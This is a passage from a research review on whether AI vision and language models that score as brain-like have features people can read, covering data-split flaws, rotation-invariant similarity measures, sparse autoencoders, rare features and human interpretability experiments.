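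Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It represents sentences from the same passage as similar and sentences from different passages as unrelated. Under the shuffled split, it beat GPT2-XL and accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in another. When they instead kept whole passages together, so that the test passages were entirely new, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The middle layers now scored best, instead of the early and late ones.

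With the split corrected, two simple properties of the text, sentence length and position in the passage, accounted for 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's remaining score in one experiment and 100% in the other. An untrained transformer happens to encode both. It adds a fixed random pattern for each position in the text, and its units have a slight positive average, so summing over the words of a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

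For trained GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues added richer properties one at a time:

| Properties of the text | Share of GPT2-XL's predictions explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus word meanings without context | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of the score therefore comes from the length and position of sentences and from the meanings of individual words. Word meanings are a real similarity between the model and the brain, and quite possibly make some features readable, but they are the least worrying part of a language model. An auditor looking for a hidden motive cares about what the model does with words in context, which accounts for very little of the score. The total score is also small, since GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance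 in the language network's voxels before any correction for noise.

A larger study by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that several of the 2021 comparisons no longer hold under the corrected split. Models that process text only from left to right, as GPT2 does, no longer consistently outperform models that process it in both directions. On all three datasets, however, language models still predicted the recordings better than fixed word meanings alone. Context therefore contributes something to the predictions, even if these datasets can't show much of it.

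Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits but warned against judging the whole field by it. A spot check of papers by several leading groups found that they had kept neighbouring data together. The three datasets are also unusual, as each has only five to ten participants and two use short or isolated sentences instead of natural stories. Other researchers, using fMRI from 100 people, found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues also acknowledge that many studies avoid the pitfalls they describe.

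A harsher test came from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, whose subtitle is *Prediction Scores Are Not Enough*. It sets four conditions for calling a model aligned:

- The model's features must predict new brain data better than simple baselines and better than deliberately spoiled features.
- The pattern of matches across brain sites must resemble the pattern between one brain and another.
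- Removing a particular kind of information from the model must harm the predictions it ought to harm.
- The match must come close to the consistency between brain recordings.

Jia applied these conditions to electrical and magnetic brain recordings of people listening to or watching stories. The language model beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, which many papers would have reported as a success. None of the 414 passed once Jia also required the model to beat the spoiled features. Two of these, the model's own features shifted in time and random features with the same number of dimensions, were among those that most often scored highest.

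The study is weaker evidence against brain-like language models than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 raw scores were above zero, so the models barely predicted the recordings, and few independent recordings remained after the checks. To show that the test could be passed, Jia replaced the model with one brain recording. The recording passed the second condition on one dataset, where the same people had been recorded repeatedly. On another dataset, even a human brain failed to match other human brains, so a model's failure there is little evidence about the model.

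Other evidence suggests that the language scores are meaningful. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations with fMRI persist when the models' activity is reduced to fewer dimensions, and that they appear only in models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the rise and fall of the scores across layers did not follow how surprising each word was or how much each layer compressed its information. This is evidence against prediction or compression as the main reason for the match, but shared word meanings remain a plausible explanation.

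### The objection from experimental psychology

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued for years that better controls won't be enough. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object to ranking models by how well they predict responses to a collection of images. Many properties occur together in ordinary photographs. Bananas, for example, are nearly always yellow and curved, so a model unit that responds to yellow and a neuron that responds to the curve will agree on nearly every photograph of one. A blue banana would separate them, but benchmarks of ordinary photographs don't include one. Bowers and colleagues conclude that prediction on such images doesn't test any hypothesis about which features account for the predictions. They want experiments that change one property while holding the others fixed, and they argue that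 current networks fail to explain most psychological findings from such experiments.

Two replies appeared alongside the article. In *Let's Move Forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, and pointed out that Brain-Score can incorporate controlled experiments as new benchmarks. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Not a Single Hypothesis but a Language for Expressing Computational Hypotheses*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that a network makes a prediction for any image, including the artificial ones psychologists use, and that when one network fails, researchers learn from the failure and build another.

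Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that a disproportionate share of models' IT scores on Brain-Score comes from the backgrounds of the images. Feather and colleagues replied that this isn't a flaw, because IT neurons carry information about more than the object's category, and a good model of IT should reproduce that information.

The replies make a good case for continuing to use neural networks as models of vision, but a weaker case that a high score today shows a model shares the brain's features. If backgrounds contribute to the score, a model could get much of it from its background features while its object features remain unlike ours, even if IT represents backgrounds too. Adding controlled experiments to Brain-Score would help, but it would mean accepting much of what Bowers asked for.

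Work on a simulated zebrafish supports the demand for new kinds of stimuli. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a language model to search for programs that predicted the fish's neural activity. The fish's true circuit was known because it was simulated. The programs the search found were highly accurate on held-out data of the familiar kind, but they failed on unfamiliar stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Supplying facts about the circuit's structure was enough to steer the search towards the real mechanism.

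Bowers's group has since extended the objection to language models. One study found that models write more reasoning text on problems that take people longer, and concluded that models and people reason alike. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) replied in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that such a correlation doesn't show a common cause.

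### Comparing models as we compare brains

Two proposals try to make a high score mean more by asking what the same comparison gives for a pair of brains.

Feather and colleagues call theirs the NeuroAI Turing Test. Turing's original test asks whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's. The new one also asks whether the machine's internal activity can pass for a brain's. Researchers choose a measure $M$ and calculate two sets of distances,

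$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{M(X_i, X_j)\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

where $X_i$ and $X_j$ are recordings from two different animals or people and $X_m$ is the activity of the model. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model isn't typically further from the brains than they are from one another.

This gives researchers a definite target. Models are close to it on the older IT benchmarks, but in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best ones fall far short of the consistency between animals. When data are scarce, a model could pass because the experiment was too small. Two monkeys make only one pair, and a statistical test with so little data will seldom find a difference. The comparison also can't detect differences that the chosen measure ignores, such as a rotation of the activity.

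*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models to brains using the kind of formula needed to predict one animal's brain responses from another's, and nothing more flexible. The inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of formulas that predicts one subject from another as accurately as possible. One-to-one matching of neurons is too strict to achieve that accuracy. A large neural network probably could, but it might also predict responses in IT from those in V1, a different visual area, and then a good match would be weak evidence of similarity.

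Thobani and colleagues first worked with artificial subjects, which were copies of one network trained from different random initial weights. Linear regression predicted one copy from another only moderately well because of the activation function, the last step in each unit, which squeezes negative values towards zero. Suppose a unit in one copy computes $x$ and a unit in the other computes $-x$. Before the activation function is applied, multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. Afterwards, the first unit is active when $x$ is positive and the second when it is negative, so no single weight can convert between them. Thobani and colleagues got much better predictions by undoing the activation function, fitting a linear map and then reapplying the function. This may help to explain an odd finding by Han and colleagues, that AlexNet predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another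 AlexNet. Linear regression probably makes the two AlexNets look less alike than they are.

The improved formula was also better at telling layers apart. For each layer of each copy, Thobani and colleagues calculated

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the same layer in other copies and $b$ its average distance from different layers. A value near 1 means that the method recognises corresponding layers and keeps the rest separate. The new formula scored higher than linear regression, RSA and a stricter method that matches individual units. In recordings from mice and people, they again found that accurate prediction between subjects was compatible with keeping brain areas apart. A measure therefore doesn't have to be loose in order to give high scores.

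Thobani and colleagues also require prediction in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model, because that is how one would compare two brains. A two-way comparison penalizes a model for features the brain lacks, which ordinary neural predictivity mostly misses. This is much closer to what an auditor needs. However, electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area, so a feature that looks foreign may have a counterpart in neurons that nobody recorded.

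## Does matching the brain's geometry imply readable features?

Most similarity scores compare the geometry of two systems, meaning the distances between each system's responses to different images. Auditors look at a model's units or at the directions in an SAE's dictionary. A good match in geometry might not help them, because many different sets of units can produce the same geometry (Khosla and Williams, 2023, *Soft Matching Distance*).

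### Rotating a model's units

The earlier example of the dog unit A and the car unit B shows the problem. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives a second model with these units:

$$P = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad Q = \frac{A + B}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Four pictures produce the following activity:

| Picture | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
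| Dog in a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone could label A and B after seeing a few pictures, but P and Q are harder to label. For example, P is zero both for a dog in a car and for an empty field. But the dog is √2 from the car and 1 from the dog in a car whether we measure with A and B or with P and Q, so RSA with straight-line distances gives both models the same score, as does linear CKA.

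Ridge regression can't separate them either. Suppose a recording site in IT cortex responds with 3A + B, so the weights are 3 and 1. In the second model, 1.41P + 2.83Q gives the same prediction for every picture. The squared weights add up to 10 in both cases, so the penalty is the same too. For any number of units and any rotation $R$, the weights $R^{\top}w$ do for the rotated activity $xR$ what $w$ did for $x$:

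$$xR \cdot R^{\top}w = x \cdot w, \qquad \lVert R^{\top}w \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$$

A high score of this kind is therefore compatible both with units that people can read and with units that nobody can.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tried this on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They studied the 256 units of its last convolutional layer. To count readable units automatically, they assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compared the places where its activity was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled for each concept. If the overlap was more than 4% of the two areas combined, the unit counted as a detector for that concept. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a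 detector.

A random rotation of the 256 units cut this number by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network was almost as accurate with the rotated units (51.7%) as with the original ones (51.9%). They didn't compare either version with a brain, but any brain-similarity score that is unaffected by rotation would be the same for both.

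The count is a rough measure of readability. The 4% overlap requirement is lenient, and a unit that responds to something outside the 1,197 concepts counts as unreadable. Human raters approved of this layer's automatic labels 71% of the time, compared with 91% for labels written by people. But these weaknesses affect the original and rotated layers alike, so they are unlikely to explain an 80% drop.

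Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, left accuracy at about 50% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### Recovering the features with an SAE

This argument applies to units, and an auditor with an SAE reads directions instead. A rotation moves directions without destroying them. Applying a rotation $R$ to both sides of the SAE formula from earlier gives

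$$Ra \approx \sum_i z_i \,(R d_i)$$

The rotated directions describe the rotated activity as well as the original directions described the original activity, and each feature is as active as before. In the example, the dog feature is now an equal mixture of P and Q. An SAE trained on the second model could find this feature, which would respond to the same pictures as unit A did.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, prove a more general result that also covers networks with more features than units. Suppose two networks have the same features but pack them into their units differently. If only a few features are active at a time, and each packing keeps different combinations of features far enough apart, then a perfect method for finding sparse features will return the same ones from both networks, apart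 from their order and sign. Real SAEs are not perfect, since repeated training runs give different results. But in principle, a model that matched the brain's geometry exactly would also share the brain's dictionary, at least for the kinds of image researchers had tested.

Real matches are far from exact, and the way a network packs its features then affects the score as well. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. For two networks that each pack the same $n$ features into $m$ units at random, the expected RSA or CKA score is roughly

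$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 1,000 features and 100 units, the score is 0.09, even though the two networks represent the same features. For two networks that share only half of their 1,000 features but have 300 units each, the same kind of calculation gives about 0.12, so the pair with less in common scores higher. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in their simulations. The calculation assumes that the two packings are unrelated. Networks that learn from similar data probably pack their features in partly similar ways, so the effect on real scores should be smaller.

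Longon and colleagues looked for it in real networks. They used fMRI recordings from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs, and predicted the voxel responses first from a network's units and then from its SAE features. In the person they report in detail, the SAE features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. Results for the other three people were similar. The SAE was trained only on the networks, without brain data. The predictions probably improved because an SAE sets weakly active features to zero, which lets it separate features that share units, while linear regression can't fully separate them.

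The gain suggests that some SAE features are closer to what the brain represents than the units are. It also means that a model can get a mediocre brain score because of how it stores its features, so the raw score is a poor guide to which model shares the most features with us. But in a middle layer of ResNet50, SAEs made two copies of the network look less alike, and regression from one copy's SAE features to the other's did worse than regression between their units. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may partly build new features instead of uncovering existing ones.

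The SAE reply weakens the rotation argument, but it also suggests a smaller role for brain similarity in making features readable. If an SAE can make the rotated and unrotated models equally readable, then their shared brain score doesn't explain why the features are readable. Brain similarity could still help if it gave the model features that make more sense to people once an SAE has separated them.

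### Preferred axes

Real networks aren't rotated at random. In many layers, an activation function sets each unit's negative values to zero. That would erase P's response to cars but leave A and B untouched, so the choice of axes matters. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the units of such a layer a privileged basis. Training favors features that line up with these units, though superposition often prevents this.

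Brains and models also seem to share some preferred axes. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that these axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that people can name some of these axes. Networks contain units selective for categories such as faces, places and food, although nothing in their training indicates that these categories matter to people.

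A score that takes the axes into account can therefore be more informative. Khosla and colleagues found that such scores separate models that standard measures rate about equally. They can also separate brain areas by how well networks match them. By standard measures, vision networks match all three main visual pathways in the human brain well. By the axis-dependent measure described in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), they clearly match only the ventral pathway, which leads to the areas that recognise objects.

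*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that if two networks are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, a linear match between them guarantees that their preferred axes also match. If this held for large models and brains, the rotated model in the example would not arise in practice. But trained networks are seldom minimal, and Zhou and colleagues' results with batch normalisation suggest that training can change the axes without much effect on accuracy.

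Language models have a weaker preference for particular axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them with fMRI recordings from the language network of people reading sentences. It matched each voxel to the one unit that correlated with it best, rather than to a mixture of units, then tested the match on new passages. It repeated this after rotating the model's representations at random, and also searched for the rotation that gave the best match.

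Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and it lowered every model's score in both. It also weakened the match between units and properties that people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original units' advantage over rotated ones mostly develops during training, since it was close to zero in untrained models.

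However, the best rotation matched nameable properties far better than the models' own axes did. So a language model's units are more meaningful than random directions, but someone who reads only the units will miss most of what the model represents. De Varda and colleagues note that in vision and hearing networks, the units come much closer to matching these properties as well as the best rotation does. Reading individual units is therefore least useful in language models, which auditors have the most reason to worry about.

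De Varda and colleagues also distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in different systems from the claim that it corresponds to something people can interpret. The two are easy to confuse, but a model and a macaque could share a unit that responds to both dogs and cars, and sharing it wouldn't make the unit any easier to label.

### Is the brain itself readable?

Many neurons in the brain respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Some neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques, for example, respond to several aspects of a task at once, and respond to different ones when the task changes. A model that reproduced such neurons would have units as hard to interpret as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars.

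Visual areas look more promising. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* describes recordings from electrodes in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. In 41% to 44% of the channels that responded to pictures, the response was proportional to an object's position along some axis, and one channel followed a scale from natural to artificial objects. The researchers themselves describe these axes as "highly interpretable", but they found them by fitting the recordings to features from an artificial network.

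Even a neuron that seems easy to interpret can mislead someone who looks only at what activates it most. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, many neurons in V4 are most active for one specific kind of image and least active for another. Unit P in the example works the same way. Its most activating images would all be dogs, so an inspector who saw only those would not learn that it also carries information about cars.

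The best-known claim that single neurons in the visual cortex are readable comes from Higgins and colleagues (2021), who studied 159 neurons in a face area of the macaque's IT cortex. They trained 400 artificial networks to compress pictures of faces into short lists of numbers, encouraging each number to control one property of the face. The networks that separated these properties better also matched the neurons more closely one-to-one. Higgins and colleagues concluded that individual neurons encode separate, meaningful properties.

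Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these recordings in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They confirmed the relationship, but found that directions mixing several neurons were more interpretable than single neurons and matched the separate properties better. They found the same gap in a ResNet50, in 449 recording sites elsewhere in macaque IT, and in fMRI data from people. In the IT recordings, some of the mixed directions responded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. In the fMRI data, mixed directions carried over from one person to another better than single voxels did.

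Klindt and colleagues used another network, not human judges, to estimate how readable these directions were. It calculated the similarity between the pictures that most activated each direction. Where human data existed, this method predicted people's choices moderately well for early layers of a ResNet50, with an accuracy measure of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1). The researchers also found the directions by grouping images that produce similar activity, which probably favours directions whose top images look alike. The gap also appeared in untrained networks, so it can't all come from features that a network or a brain has learned.

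With those reservations, the results suggest that the visual cortex, like a modern vision model, is more readable through directions than through single cells. A model that copied IT neuron by neuron would probably still need an SAE or a similar tool before anyone could audit it.

### Rare features

A brain score barely reflects features that were rarely active during the comparison, and an SAE can't change that, though it can undo a rotation. Suppose researchers use RSA to compare a model and a brain on 1,000 images, which make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A feature that is active on only one image affects the 999 pairs that include that image, or 0.2% of the total.

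Let the model and the brain match perfectly apart from this one feature, which the brain lacks. Suppose it moves its image away from every other image by a full standard deviation of the distances, which is a large effect. If that image's distances were otherwise typical, the RSA score falls from 1 to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.002 \times 0.998}} \approx 0.999$$

Noise in the recordings would hide a difference that small, and often there would be no difference at all. If the feature is active on one image in 100,000, a random set of 1,000 images has only about a 1% chance of including an example. Neural predictivity is no better, since it mostly misses unmatched features. Measures that depend on the axes don't solve the problem either, because they can only compare responses to the images researchers used.

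Actual brain scores seem to depend on even less of a model than this suggests. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from many vision networks with fMRI recordings. Each network's similarity to the brain barely changed when they kept fewer than ten of its dimensions, the ones it shared most widely with other networks. If the same holds for DINOv2, more than 750 of its 768 dimensions could contain almost anything with little effect on the score.

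A feature can also have little influence on the score but a large influence on what the model does. *Representation biases* (2025) shows that networks represent some features much more strongly than others even when both matter to the computation. Simple features account for more of the variation in a network's activity than complex ones, and the paper reports a similar advantage for features common in the training data. Two systems can therefore score as highly similar when they share only the simple, common features. An auditor is often looking for complex or rare features, such as a response to a phrase that occurs once in a million documents.

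Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions that best matched the brain were those that different networks had in common. Dimensions peculiar to one network matched less well, and a fault peculiar to one model is more likely to be among them. These results count against the guess that a model that represents dogs, cars and faces as we do also represents unusual things as we do, though the guess is reasonable because such a model has learned from a world much like ours.

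Researchers could also choose their images to make a rare feature common. In the skin-cancer program mentioned earlier, the worrying feature responds to rulers. If 100 of the 1,000 images contained a ruler, the feature would change the distance between every image with a ruler and every image without one. That is 90,000 pairs, or 18% of the total. A brain comparison could then detect the feature, but to choose those images, the researchers would already have to suspect that rulers were the problem.

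## Are the features of more human-like vision models easier for people to identify?

Two groups of researchers have compared how human-like different models are with how well people can identify what the models' units or features respond to. The first group, in 2023, found no benefit from human-likeness, but its test had a flaw that makes models hard to compare. The second group, in 2026, used a better test and found clearer features in models that sort objects into broad categories as people do, but it tested only six models. Both groups measured similarity to human behaviour, not to brain recordings.

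### Choosing between two pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies adapted. One side of a screen shows nine pictures that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new pictures appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Someone who understands the unit should be right nearly every time, compared with half the time by guessing.

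Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the examples were ordinary photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and close to 50% when there were no examples. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it, which suggested that later studies could recruit members of the public.

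The 92% is close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. They also warned that the task could not show how useful such examples are for comparing one network with another. Three participants said that the weakly activating pictures were important to their decisions. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how they had done it.

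### Nine models compared

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was the first large comparison between models using the task. The nine models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs and others from 400 million captioned pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

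People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs, and no model was easier to read than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Zimmermann and colleagues compared these scores with each model's position on the model-vs-human benchmark, which ranks models by how closely their decisions agree with people's. Models with more human-like decisions did not have more readable units. When the examples were synthetic, units were less readable in models that named objects more accurately.

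The study could have missed a modest benefit. Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models, the smallest difference they considered practically important.

The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with new pictures from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top. Performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that people understood well in the easier version were not reliably understood in the harder one. This matters for audits because the input that reveals a fault may activate a feature only moderately.

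Nine models are too few to establish a general trend, and testing people is expensive. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares the new pictures with the examples using DreamSim, the similarity measure released alongside NIGHTS. For individual units, the program's scores correlated with human scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. They ran it on more than 70 million units from 835 models. Models that were better at naming objects tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5, and InceptionV1 had the most readable units.

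This sample is large enough to show that units don't become more readable as models become more capable. But it includes no measure of human-likeness and covers only single units. More capable models may spread their features over more units, in which case an SAE might still recover clear features.

### Answering correctly without understanding the unit

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that studying only single units can hide differences between models. They compared two older image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, they also used a dictionary method similar to an SAE to find a related direction, and tested whether people understood the direction better than the unit.

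Their first experiment exposed a shortcut in the task. If the weakly activating pictures are all of monkeys and one of the two new pictures shows a monkey, a participant can rule it out without any idea of what the unit responds to. In two further experiments, they therefore chose weakly activating pictures that showed the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones. People then chose correctly this often:

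| | Single units | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The two models' units are about equally readable, but ResNet50's dictionary directions are clearer. ResNet50 also spreads its directions over more units, which would explain why its units are no easier to read. The nine models in the 2023 comparison may therefore differ more than their similar scores suggest.

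Matching the objects removed only part of the shortcut, and the 2023 comparison had not matched them. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much the shortcut raised scores in the original task. They replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Without the shortcut, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, so the shortcut helps more with ResNet-50.

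In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But subtraction is not the only reasonable correction. A common correction for guessing also divides by the room left above the baseline:

$$\frac{83 - 60}{100 - 60} = 0.58, \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} = 0.57$$

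By this calculation, the two models tie. Either way, ResNet-50's three-point lead is not evidence that its units are clearer. Most of the nine models differed by only a few points, and a shortcut that adds ten points to one model's score and four to another's could easily create or hide differences of that size. The 2023 study is therefore only weak evidence against a benefit from human-likeness.

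### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues therefore used the clicking and describing tasks introduced earlier, which have no wrong picture to rule out, and tested SAE features instead of single units. They call performance on the clicking task localizability and performance on the describing task semanticity.

To compare similar features across models, Colin and colleagues used the same set of 559 photographs, each showing a different broad kind of object, for every model. For each photograph, they tested the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction of the object. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the model. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

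A click earns a score according to how active the feature is at that spot. Let $p$ be the share of the picture where the feature is less active than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the share where it is less active than its average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scoring is slightly stricter for compact features. A click scores 0.5 on a spot with average activity and 1 on the most active spot. Suppose someone clicks where a feature is more active than in 95% of the picture. If the feature is compact, with 80% of the picture below average, the click scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20, or 0.875. If the feature is spread out, with half of the picture below average, the same click scores 0.95.

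Colin and colleagues calculated two scores for the descriptions. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the parts of the example pictures where the feature is most active, according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. Plausibility scores in this study range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions would be expected to score 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

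Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned to name objects from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large general collections and serve as a starting point for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions. All except the smaller ViT-S are about the same size.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
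|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on all three measures of readability. The 15-point gap in localizability between ViT-B and DINOv2 is much larger than most differences in the older task. The clicking and describing tasks gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the measures, so they probably measure a real property of the models' features.

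The gap between ViT-B and the best foundation models is less certain, because the heat maps that show where a feature is active are estimates. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method of making heat maps, ViT-B scored 73.8, only just ahead of DINOv3 at 72.4 and CLIP at 72.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP were still well behind, at 64.9 and 57.8.

The choice of features may also favour ViT-S and ViT-B. Colin and colleagues tested the features that matter most for naming objects, the task these two models were trained on. This would rarely include features such as those DINOv2 uses to estimate depth. The results therefore apply to the features each model uses to name objects, and an auditor may need to understand others.

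A participant could also do fairly well without understanding a feature by always clicking on the main object, although the instructions warned that the feature might be elsewhere. This strategy would raise scores on features that lie on objects and lower them on DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features. A control group that clicked without seeing any examples would show how much the strategy affects scores, as the control experiment did for the older task.

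### Confident misreadings

People were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worse at locating them than any other model's. DINOv2 also came last on agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, average confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

This casts doubt on studies that ask people whether a feature makes sense. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 people look at pictures of a feature and say whether it was interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"). A model like DINOv2 could do well on such a test even if people often misread its features.

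In the 2023 comparison, people's confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost all models, as long as the examples were photographs. Confidence can therefore help separate a model's clearer units from its less clear ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is easier to understand. For an auditor, confidently misreading a feature is worse than finding it confusing, because a confident auditor is unlikely to go back and check it.

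### What goes with readable features

Colin and colleagues then compared the readability scores with other properties of the six models, including several forms of human-likeness. The THINGS dataset tests coarse-grained agreement with people's similarity judgments, NIGHTS tests fine-grained agreement, and Levels, by Muttenthaler and colleagues, tests both and a level in between. Another measure is whether the model relies on the same regions of a picture that people attend to.

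Locality, by contrast, isn't a measure of human-likeness. It measures how far a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the picture. If $x$ lists the activity at each of $n$ pixels, locality is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a picture with only four pixels, a feature that is active at one of them has a locality of 1. A feature that is equally active at two has 0.59, and one that is equally active at all four has 0.

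| Property of the model | Correlation with localizability | With plausibility | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse-grained similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate similarity (Levels) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Fine-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine-grained similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
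| Shared attention regions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy at naming objects | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

Only the correlations for locality and THINGS were statistically significant, so only some forms of human-likeness seem to help. Models that group animals with animals and tools with tools tend to have features that people can identify. It makes no clear difference whether a model agrees with people about which of two photographs of a terrier is more similar to a third, or whether it attends to the same parts of a picture. Colin and colleagues point out that a model can attend to the right region and still represent it in a way that people can't understand.

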